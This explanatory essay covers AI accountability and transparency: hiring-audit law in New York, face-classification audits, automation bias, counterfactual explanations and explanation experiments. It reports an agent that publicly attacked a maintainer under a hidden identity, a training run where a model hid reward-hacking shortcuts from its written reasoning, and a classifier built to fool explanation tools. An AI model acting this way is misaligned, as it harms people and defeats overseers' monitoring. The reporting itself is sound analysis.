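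Nguyen and colleagues listed 20 conditions for unaccountability, drawn from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and looked for them in a real incident. Someone had set up an AI agent with OpenClaw, an open-source tool, and the agent proposed a code change to matplotlib, a popular software library. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent used a human-seeming identity, and for over a week nobody could identify the person behind it. The researchers found 17 of the 20 conditions in the incident.

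That count is less striking than it sounds, because some of the conditions, such as the software not being a legal person, would hold for almost any AI system today. A working registration rule for agents would also have removed the maintainer's most pressing difficulty by giving him a person to complain to. Nguyen and colleagues place most of the conditions between easy to fix and impossible. They write that where the missing capacities make accountability impossible, governance can only relocate or contain it, for instance by making people liable regardless of fault.

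Their argument therefore supports the premise that the machine can't be responsible, but it doesn't show that nobody else is. It also points to organisations that benefit from being unaccountable and have little wish to change that. Matthias has come to see a similar obstacle. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap requires taking on the big technology companies and rich people who "can afford to ignore every rule".

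## Does accountability make outcomes fairer?

Accountability should give an organisation a reason to correct unfair results. The simplest way to test this is to measure a disparity before and after someone holds the organisation accountable for it. Much of the evidence is instead about compliance, such as whether an employer published an audit, which it could do without changing whom it hires.

### Naming companies in public

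*Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, audited software that classifies photographed faces as male or female. They tested products from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++, on photographs of African and European members of parliament. The products misclassified fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men, but about 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru named the companies when they published the results.

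In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives each product's error rate for darker-skinned women.

| Product | Named in *Gender Shades* | Original audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
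| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months that narrowed the gaps in error rates between men and women and between darker- and lighter-skinned people. Overall error fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. So the gaps narrowed mainly because the products made fewer mistakes about the people for whom they had worked worst, which is the kind of equality most people would want.

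The audit probably hastened these changes, given how quickly all three companies acted on the problem it had publicised, but the comparison with Amazon and Kairos can't show by how much. Raji and Buolamwini measured Amazon and Kairos only once, so their figures don't show whether those companies were improving too. IBM's new version was not far ahead of Kairos's product and was much further behind Microsoft's. Software companies also release new versions regardless of audits, and any general improvement would probably help darker-skinned women most because the systems made the most errors on them.

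Amazon also released an updated version of its software after *Actionable Auditing* named it, according to *Saving Face* (2020), which Raji and Buolamwini wrote with four colleagues. The 2020 study used a different collection of faces, and companies that had already faced a public audit still had smaller disparities than the others. This makes it less likely that they had merely tuned their software to the original photographs.

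The same study also supports a common objection to audits, that organisations improve only what is being checked. Amazon's and Microsoft's disparities were smallest when their software guessed a person's sex, the task on which researchers had publicly audited them. *Saving Face* suggests that outside audits may give companies a reason to fix only the audited tasks. Alternatively, guessing sex may be easier than the other tasks. But if the objection is right, a company could pass a well-publicised test while its other features continued to fail the same people.

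These audits measured software's errors in classifying people's sex. Whether such an error harms someone depends on how a deployer uses the classification, for example to deny a loan or a job.

### What New York makes employers publish

Public audits of this kind depend on researchers choosing a company to test, but New York City requires audits of some hiring software. The city enacted Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, according to the *AEDT FAQ* from its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

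*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains how auditors calculate impact ratios. If the software selects candidates, the auditor works out the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest rate. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, which just meets the four-fifths rule of thumb.

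Many tools score candidates, and the employer chooses the cut-off. For these tools, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median of the whole sample. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. But the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men. Men then have a 16% chance of an interview and women 4%, a ratio of 0.25. The employer can still publish a ratio of 1, because the law doesn't require the audit to consider the employer's actual cut-off.

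The audits also don't show how many well-qualified people in each group the software turned away. They don't have to cover disability or age, although age discrimination is the basis of the nationwide claim in *Mobley v. Workday*. Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software without breaking that law, though the employer might well break other laws against discrimination.

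The law relies on publicity instead. Job seekers would avoid employers with biased software, and employers would choose fairer products to attract candidates and avoid lawsuits. This can work only if employers publish the audits and job seekers find them.

### Letting employers decide whether the law applies

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested this a few months after enforcement began. They had 155 students act as job seekers and spend up to 30 minutes searching each of 391 employers' websites. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent other kinds of work.

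Local Law 144 applies only if the software's output is the sole basis for the decision, counts for more than any other factor, or is used to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment. The employer decides whether any of these is true, so the figures can't establish that about 95% of employers were breaking the law.

Suppose two employers rent the same software for scoring CVs. One gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions and two other factors 30% each, so the law requires an audit. The other gives the score 30% and an interview 70%, so it doesn't need one. Applicants can't see the weights, and nobody outside the second employer would know if it was mistaken or lying about them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance": a missing audit could be legal or a violation, and the public can't tell which. Of the 26 employers that answered their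 questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer elsewhere in the study had published an audit with a long disclaimer explaining that its software wasn't covered.

This freedom could do some good, because an employer might give a biased score less weight to escape the law. But employers have a strong reason not to publish bad results. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or about $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and an impact ratio below 0.8 on the employer's own website would help the person suing, so a lawyer might reasonably advise that publishing is riskier than not publishing.

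Some evidence suggests that employers do act defensively in this way. In interviews for a companion study, several auditing firms said some of their clients had paid for an audit of software the law covered and then declined to post the audit. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down an audit containing ratios below 0.8, although it may have stopped using the software.

### What the published audits can show

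Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that the students found were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Yet people in the auditing industry had said in interviews that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall short of that rule. The most likely explanation is that employers with good results were more willing to publish them, although Wright and colleagues can't prove this.

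Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in all. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is a share of audits, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier nine in 386, which is a share of individual ratios. Those 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, an average of about 30 each. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, a report with 30 ratios would have about an even chance of containing at least one that low. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that hiring software got worse.

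Nor does a ratio above 0.8 show that a tool treats people equally, because auditors often don't know who the applicants are. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If *s* is the number of people in a group whom the software selected, *n* the number who applied and *x* the number of applicants whose group is unknown, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere between

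*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

The lower limit assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to this group and that the software rejected them all. The upper limit assumes that it selected them all. Suppose another 50 people applied in the example with 100 men and 100 women, and nobody recorded their sex. The women's selection rate could be as low as 40/150, or 27%, and as high as 90/150, or 60%. If the men's rate stays at 50%, the women's impact ratio could range from 0.53 to 1.2, although the published figure would be 0.8.

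With these extreme assumptions, 70% of the published ratios could really have been below 0.8. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the unknown applicants were divided among the groups in the same way as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. An employer can therefore safely conclude little from a good result when it doesn't know which groups its applicants belong to, though neither percentage is an estimate of how many tools are biased.

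The law lets auditors use test data when an employer has too few records, and in some cases they generated applicants' scores at random. Random scores will usually look fair because they have no connection to anyone's sex or race. An employer can also rely on records pooled from other companies that use the same software, even if few or none come from its own hiring. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) adds that employers can leave out some historical data, such as particular periods, as long as they disclose this.

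Auditors could follow the rules and still produce a misleading result, and the rules give them room to choose a flattering one. In interviews, auditing firms described similar worries about cherry-picking. The existence of an audit is therefore weak evidence that the software is fair, even when the employer has complied fully.

The audits also can't show whether outcomes improved. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 but could match only 13 of them with a report from 2024. Some of the newer reports seemed to use data from the same period as the old ones, and some employers had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address. Even a perfect series of audits would cover only what the software did. To find out whether Local Law 144 changed hiring, researchers would have to compare whom the covered employers hired before and after July 2023 with whom similar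 employers elsewhere hired, but they can't identify all the covered employers. Wright and colleagues concluded that nobody could tell whether the law was reducing discrimination, increasing it or making it harder to monitor.

### Enforcement

The weak results may reflect poor enforcement more than a general flaw in compulsory audits. DCWP has relied on complaints, but rejected applicants seldom know that software scored them, let alone how much weight the employer gave the score. The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reviewed the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's auditors called the city's helpline about hiring software, 75% of their calls never reached the agency.

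The agency had examined 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The agency had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. Under Bovens's definition of accountability, New York had created a forum that could question employers but hardly did so.

This may be changing. The agency agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the software where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decisions one of his early priorities. The law firm advises companies in the city to list the automated hiring tools they use.

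Stricter enforcement would probably lead to more and better audits, but it might not make hiring much fairer, because an employer with a low impact ratio would still only have to publish it. Wright and colleagues recommend a minimum ratio, a central collection of audits, and a definition that covers any software that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the score. Only the minimum would directly require employers to change their results, although it could give employers and auditors more reason to manipulate the ratio.

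### Dropping the software

An organisation can also respond to criticism by withdrawing the system. Twitter once used software to choose which part of a picture to show in a preview. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) recounts that independent researchers and Twitter's own staff found the software was more likely to highlight white faces, and that the company stopped using it for most previews. Twitter showed full pictures instead, so the software no longer chose whose face to leave out.

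Hiring is different because an employer with 500 applicants for one job has to reject 499 of them, with or without software. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs based in New York City but still used them elsewhere. Stopping removes any software bias from those decisions, but hiring would become less equal if the software had an impact ratio of 0.75 and the recruiters who replaced it had one of 0.65. No one would see this in a published audit, because the law doesn't require employers to audit their recruiters.

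Withdrawing the software might still be an improvement, because the people who replace it may be fairer. Wright and colleagues think the law's most promising effect is that employers reconsider whether they need these tools, but they acknowledge that this could increase or decrease discrimination overall. To find out, an employer would have to calculate the same ratios for its recruiters before withdrawing the software.

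### Making one person answer

These measures put pressure on companies. Another approach is to make individual users of the software justify their decisions, in the hope that they will check its output more carefully. Psychologists have done most of the research on this in simulated cockpits, where they studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment in which 80 students steered a simulated aircraft, watched its gauges and pressed a button whenever something needed attention. Half also had an automated aid that told them when to act. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to report six and gave wrong instructions about another six.

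On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events it failed to report, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although they knew that the aid could be wrong and the gauges were always right. Yet overall they responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without the aid. Similarly, a bank's scoring model might reduce the total number of bad decisions while loan officers overlooked mistakes they would once have caught.

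In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability would reduce automation bias. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of both kinds of mistake.

Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation bias*, an experiment first published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some pilots that they would be accountable, but this made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, were more likely to check the automation and made fewer errors. A personal sense of accountability may work where an imposed one doesn't, or careful pilots may tend to feel accountable. Perhaps imposed accountability added little because the pilots' job already made them answerable for their passengers' safety.

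It isn't clear how far any of this applies to a loan officer. In an Arizona State University thesis on accountability, Wilkins noted that most of the research had looked at how people deal with other people, and surprisingly little at automation. The cockpit experiments also counted errors but didn't compare how they affected different groups.

Fewer errors could make lending fairer, though. The lender with groups A and B refuses 60 creditworthy people in group A and 100 in group B. If accountable loan officers corrected half of these mistakes in each group, the true positive rate would rise from 90% to 95% in group A and from 75% to 87.5% in group B, shrinking the gap from 15 points to 7.5. This depends on the officers being equally careful with both groups. If they took more care with applicants who reminded them of themselves, the gap could grow.

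The effect of accountability also depends on what the officer has to answer for. In a 1999 review of research on accountability, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock distinguished between having to justify how a decision was made and having to answer for its outcome. They concluded that people think most carefully and self-critically when they know in advance that they will have to explain their process to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. People tend to say what the audience wants to hear if they know what that is, and to defend their decision if they learn only after committing to it that they must explain themselves.

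A bank that judged its loan officer by results would create another problem, because it would see which of his approved loans went bad but not which of the applicants he refused would have repaid. His safest choice would be to refuse any applicant he doubts, and the lender in the example above already refuses creditworthy people in group B more often.

The officer who handled the woman's €10,000 application has a different reason to be defensive, because he must justify his decision when he overrides the software but not when he agrees with it. A bank that wanted him to check the software's work could tell him, before he starts reviewing applications, that he will have to explain a random selection of his decisions, including those where he agreed with the software.

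## What transparency is

A loan officer who must explain why he agreed with a score needs to know what produced it, but the officer in the loan case sees only the result on his screen. Transparency means that a given audience can get information about a system's use, workings, decisions or effects. Calling a lender transparent is therefore vague unless we specify what the information is about and who can get it. For the bank's scoring software, the possibilities include the following.

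| Information about | Affected person | Reviewer | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the bank uses AI | A notice with the application form | A mark on each figure that came from software | A register of systems in use | A list of the bank's automated decisions |
| How the developer built it | The kinds of data it uses | Known weaknesses, such as few young borrowers in the records | The model, its training data and test results | A summary of the data and tests |
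| Why one decision came out as it did | Reasons she can act on or dispute | The facts that moved the score most | A sample of case files | Nothing, since her finances are private |
| How outcomes fall across groups | Error rates for people like her | Groups the model tends to misjudge | Approval and error rates, with the data behind them | Published rates |

A bank can do well in one cell of this table and badly in another. The printout of 500 decision trees is useful to a regulator, who can employ someone to run it, but not to the applicant. She could learn from published error rates whether the bank wrongly refuses one group more often than another, but not why it refused her.

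### Three sources of opacity

In *How the machine thinks* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell gives three reasons why people can't see how a credit score, a spam filter or a similar system works.

Some AI systems are opaque because a company or government keeps their workings secret, perhaps to protect its business or to stop people from cheating. The remedy is disclosure, either to the public or to an auditor who promises to keep the details confidential.

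Another barrier to transparency is lack of expertise. Most people can't read code, so publishing it would not help them much. They need education, or a journalist or consumer group that can read it for them.

The last obstacle to transparency is the nature of the model. Large-scale machine learning produces calculations that don't match how people reason, so even an expert with full access may be unable to explain a result. The options are to use a simpler model, test the system's behaviour from outside, or avoid using machine learning for that kind of decision.

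All three sources of opacity apply to the loan. The supplier calls its formula a trade secret. If a court made the supplier publish it, the applicant couldn't read it without learning to program. Even then, the formula would be hard to follow, because her two years in the job raised the estimate in 140 trees and lowered it in 90. The source of opacity matters because a company may call its model a black box when secrecy is the only obstacle to understanding it.

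### What developers disclose

Secrecy is the easiest of the three to measure because researchers can count what companies publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has done this since 2023. It uses 100 indicators of disclosure to score developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average of 40.69 points. The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, how people use their models and what effects the models have. Six of the 13, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for disclosing information about the model, such as its size and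 architecture (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

The fall in scores since 2024 probably overstates how much less companies disclose. The 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators, and it made several of them harder to meet. Also, only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier, and companies that write their own reports tend to score higher. But some of the decline is real. In 2024 AI21 Labs, one of the top three, published the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

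The intended audience may be changing too. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which covers 13 organisations, reports that developers increasingly share information in private and have made uneven progress on telling the public about their models' effects. Private disclosure may give a regulator everything it needs, but it doesn't help a bank that wants to know what data went into a model before building a lending tool on it.

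A company earns a point on the index for disclosing a test, whatever the result, so a high score isn't evidence that its model is fair.

### What would have changed the decision

A refused applicant often wants to know what would have got her the loan. A counterfactual explanation names a change to her data that would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations as a way for people to understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without the company having to reveal its model. A program looks for altered data *x*′ that make this sum as small as possible:

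λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *x* is the applicant's real data, *f*(*x*′) is the score the altered data would receive, and *y*′ is the score she needs. The squared term grows as the altered score moves away from that target, and the distance *d* grows with the size of the changes to her data. The number λ sets how much weight a missed target gets relative to a large change, and the program raises λ until the altered score is close enough to the target.

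Suppose the woman from the loan case tries a smaller lender, whose formula fits on one line:

score = 0.5 × income in thousands of euros + 10 × years employed − 20 × missed payments

The pass mark is 40. She earns €40,000, has been in her job for two years and has one missed payment on record, from her time in hospital. Her score is 20 + 20 − 20, or 20. Any one of three changes would raise it to exactly 40.

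| Change | Distance in plain units | Distance relative to typical differences |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €80,000 instead of €40,000 | 40 | 40 ÷ 20 = 2 |
| Four years employed instead of two | 2 | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 |
| No missed payment instead of one | 1 | 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 |

In the middle column, €1,000, one year and one payment count as equally large changes, so the nearest passing applicant is the one with no missed payment. This result is arbitrary because it would change if the lender counted income in millions. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommended dividing each change by how much people typically differ on that factor. In the last column, the assumed typical differences are €20,000, four years and half a payment, and the nearest passing applicant is the one with four years in the job.

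The result also depends on λ. With the distances in the last column and λ = 0.01, the sum is smallest at 3.875 years, which gives a score of 38.75 and another refusal. With λ = 1, the score is 39.99, which is close enough to round up.

All three changes in the table are true answers to her question, and there are many more, such as an income of €60,000 together with three years in the job. But she may give up if the lender tells her to double her income, and she will probably wait if it tells her to stay in her job for another two years. Only the missed payment gives her something to dispute now, because she can show that she was in hospital. A lender that wants to avoid a dispute can mention only her time in the job without saying anything false, so whoever chooses the explanation has a good deal of control over what the applicant does next.

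Wachter and colleagues suggested giving people several counterfactuals, which makes this kind of selection harder. But the counterfactuals are still not promises, because the lender may have replaced its formula by the time she has been in her job for four years.

### How much each factor counted

Another common method gives each factor a weight. Anyone can read the weights in a one-line formula, but how many points the applicant lost for a factor depends on whom the lender compares her with.

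The official comments on the American rule about refusal letters suggest a comparison with applicants who only just qualified. Suppose these applicants average an income of €60,000, three years in the job and one missed payment, which comes to 40 points. Compared with them, the woman loses 10 points on income, 10 on employment and none on missed payments. Her letter would give income and employment as the reasons, although she would have got the loan without the missed payment. If the lender compared her with someone who had the same €60,000 and three years but a clean record, she would lose 20 points for the missed payment, and it would become the main reason.

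The 500 trees don't assign points to each factor, so engineers have to estimate how much each one counted. One technique, SHAP, starts with the model's average estimate and adds the applicant's facts one at a time. It repeats this for every possible order, or a sample of orders, and averages how far each fact moved the estimate. Another technique, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs them through the model and fits a simple weighted formula to the results.

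Both techniques rely on feeding the model artificial data, and a dishonest company could exploit that. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a classifier that judged real people by race alone but switched to a rule based on a harmless factor when it detected artificial data. The explanations then often pointed to that factor instead of race.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read instead of explaining black-box models. If an explanation matched the model in every case, she reasoned, it could replace the model. Any simpler explanation must be wrong about some cases, and an applicant can't tell whether hers is one of them.

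Rudin also reports that, contrary to common belief, readable models often predict as well or nearly as well as other models when the data has meaningful columns, such as income or previous convictions. Her best-known example is a list of three rules that uses age, sex and the number of previous offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. On data from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, the commercial score that ProPublica criticised.

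This is a strong argument about lending, where the data come in such columns, and SCHUFA, a large credit agency, made the change in 2026 by adopting a score with twelve published criteria. The argument is weaker for photographs or free text, for which no one has found short rules that work nearly as well as large models. A readable model can also be unfair. Rudin's list predicts the arrest of any male defendant aged 18 to 20, and some people will object to that rule, but they can at least see what it is.

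Companies have a commercial reason to resist transparency, because it is hard to charge much for a simple formula that a customer could easily copy.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose, which reads much more like a loan officer's explanation than a table of weights does. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for bad behaviour. But the written reasoning may leave out what led to the answer.

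In October 2026, Google reported on a training run that had put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, examines how often the model took shortcuts, meaning tricks that earn a high grade without doing the task properly (also known as reward hacking). Over the course of training, words about hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

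Someone who checked only the reasoning would therefore have missed about one in nine shortcuts at first and more than one in three later. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the pressure probably caused the decline in mentions.

The run was small, and Google did not use it for any product. It also concerned tricks for getting better grades, not decisions about people. Still, a lender could run into the same problem. Suppose a bank has a language model assess applications and write the refusal letters, and its engineers penalise the model whenever a letter mentions the applicant's neighbourhood. The model might stop using the neighbourhood or only stop mentioning it, and the letters would look the same either way. To find out which had happened, the bank would have to change the neighbourhood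 on a set of applications and see whether the decisions changed.

### The right to an explanation

European law now requires an explanation to match what actually happened. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the Austrian phone customer's case in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The credit agency had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, yet the profile behind the refusal treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". If the Austrian court found that the two results differed, the agency would have to explain the difference.

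The Court based this right on contestation, since people can't effectively contest an automated decision without first understanding the reasons for it.

It was less clear how much the customer could demand. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should get the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account. The CJEU did not consider a complex formula a suitable explanation. It suggested instead stating how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

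That is sensible for a customer who wants to understand the decision. The risk is that a court might accept the lender's one-line explanation, "You would have passed with four years in your job", even though it omits the missed payment, the one factor the applicant could dispute. She could find the missed payment by using her separate right to see the data the lender holds about her, but she would not learn that it was why she was refused the loan.

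The agency had also relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where that access would reveal a company's trade secrets. The Court ruled out such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. This arrangement suits the different audiences well, because the authority can hire an expert to check the formula and the customer gets an account she can follow.

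Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a further right, to ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies to decisions that the deployer bases on the output of most kinds of high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person asking, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

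Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 does not require the decision to be based solely on automated processing, so the bank could not avoid it by pointing to the loan officer. It also places the duty on the deployer, so the bank could not send the applicant to its supplier. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and it depends on the Act's high-risk category, whose duties for lending the EU has postponed to December 2027. The account of the system's "role" could also be thin. The bank could describe that role by saying "The score was one of several factors our officer considered," and the applicant would learn almost nothing from it.

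### Testing the case for transparency

One argument for transparency is that a bank owes a loan applicant its reasons out of respect for her, whether or not they change anything. On this view the bank must give its real reasons, and a counterfactual (a change that would have got her approved) is not enough if the bank picked it to keep her quiet.

Other arguments depend on what people do with the information. It should help an applicant contest a wrong decision and help someone find errors. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford questioned such hopes in *Seeing without knowing* (2018), which lists ten limits of transparency. Information may change nothing if those who receive it have no power. It can expose private details, or hide an important fact among many unimportant ones. It can go out of date when the system changes. Transparency also often leaves individuals to find, interpret and act on the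 information themselves.

The Austrian customer's experience supports the point about power. In October 2019, a court found that the agency had not given her meaningful information, and the court's decision became final. The agency told her nothing more, yet the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, turned down her request to enforce it. When the CJEU ruled in February 2025, more than five years after the court confirmed her right to an explanation, she still had not received one.

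Ananny and Crawford argue more broadly that looking inside a model reveals too little, because the result also depends on the people and institutions around it. In the loan case, the model contains neither the 10% cut-off nor the officer's workload of forty files a day. This is a good reason to make more than the model transparent, but it doesn't count against transparency itself.

Whether transparency helps people find errors depends on who receives the information. A refused applicant can spot a mistake in her own record but not a pattern across a whole group. Researchers can sometimes find such a pattern without access to the model, as Buolamwini and Gebru did by testing face-classification software.

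Trade secrecy is a stronger objection to some disclosures than to others. If competitors knew the small lender's formula was a weighted sum and could get scores for four suitably different applications, they could work out all three weights and any constant. A lender that spent years finding those weights would lose its advantage. This is a reason not to publish scores and formulas freely, but not a reason to withhold them from a regulator. The objection hardly applies to error rates by group, which reveal very little about how a model works.

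The other standard objection to transparency is that people will game the system. If a bank announced that it investigated every transfer above €9,000, fraudsters would send €8,900. In lending, the danger depends on whether people can change a factor without changing their ability to repay. Someone who starts paying on time after learning that missed payments lower their score by 20 points has become a better borrower. But if applicants learn that having two credit cards raises their score, those with one can apply for another without becoming any more likely to repay. So a lender has a better case for hiding the weight of credit cards than that of missed payments, though it might do better to drop a factor that is so easy to manipulate.

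Some people can still game a system when its workings are secret. A broker who has seen several hundred applications and their results can guess which factors matter, and will tell paying clients.

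## Does transparency make outcomes fairer?

Even if the lender with groups A and B sent an honest, clear letter to everyone it refused, none of the letters would show that it refuses creditworthy people more often in group B. Somebody has to count decisions across both groups to find that out.

Many people expect explanations to make AI fairer. According to *Beyond XAI* (2023), 26 of 28 sets of AI principles that addressed explainability also discussed fairness. For *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) reviewed 175 articles and sorted the alleged benefits into seven typical claims, such as that explanations let people report on bias, reduce it or judge a system's fairness for themselves. The claims were often vague, gave no reason why the kind of fairness in question mattered, or overstated what the methods can do.

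Deck and colleagues describe articles that mistakenly treated a low weight on gender, a protected trait, as a guarantee that a model selects men and women equally often. A model that ignores gender can still penalise women by marking down graduates of women's colleges. A model can also use a protected trait to make its decisions fairer. Suppose students from one ethnic group score 50 points lower on an admissions test than equally able students from another, because fewer of them can pay for coaching or a second attempt. A formula that adds 50 points to their scores uses ethnicity to treat equally able people alike. An auditor who checked only the weights on protected traits would wrongly approve the model that penalises women and reject the admissions formula.

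### Professors and teachers

Deck and colleagues assessed arguments. To find out what explanations do to decisions, researchers have to run experiments.

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people to decide whether short biographies belonged to professors or teachers, a judgment that matters when recruiters search for candidates online. Everyone saw the same 14 biographies with the same AI recommendations, eight right and six wrong. All six errors followed gender stereotypes, with the AI labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

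A third of the participants saw no explanation. Another third saw highlights on words related to the job, such as "research", and the rest saw highlights on words associated with gender, such as "husband" and "wife". The highlights came from two real models that used different words but made the same prediction for each of the 14 people.

The explanations did not help people spot errors. Participants were right 59.5% of the time without an explanation, 56.9% with the job-related highlights and 58.0% with the gendered ones, differences small enough to be due to chance. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 57%.

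People who saw gendered words highlighted rated the AI's fairness at 2.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.5 among those who saw job-related words highlighted. They were also 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation, according to *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary by Gallaga. But they overrode correct recommendations as well as wrong ones, and the ratio between the two did not improve.

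Even so, the gendered highlights spread errors more evenly between women and men. Without an explanation, people mistook about 41% of the female professors and 22% of the male professors for teachers, a gap of 19.3 points. The gendered highlights cut this gap to 9.7 points, while the job-related highlights widened it. Part of the improvement came from people mistaking more male professors for teachers, which did not help the women. The improvement also depended on the AI's errors all following stereotypes, so that distrusting its predictions about women and men happened to narrow the gap.

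The job-related highlights made the final decisions less fair, even though they made the same recommendations look fairer. This is the more worrying result, because a company would much rather show its staff job-related reasons.

### Gender and women's colleges

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment on lending with 350 people. They took real records from the loan website Prosper and gave each borrower an invented gender, so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid on time. A model trained on these records learned to favour men. Each participant first judged ten applicants, and the model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay. The women's predicted repayment rate was two-thirds of the men's, which fails the four-fifths rule.

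Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's university instead, which served as a proxy for gender because the model penalised women's colleges. Some people in each group also saw a chart of how much each fact had counted for or against the applicant.

People were more likely to notice that the AI was unfair when the chart showed gender, but not when it showed a college. Yet in both cases, the charts lowered approvals for women and left approvals for men about the same. One participant wrote of an applicant from a women's college that she "didn't go to a good college". Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people rationalise an unfair prediction instead of challenging it.

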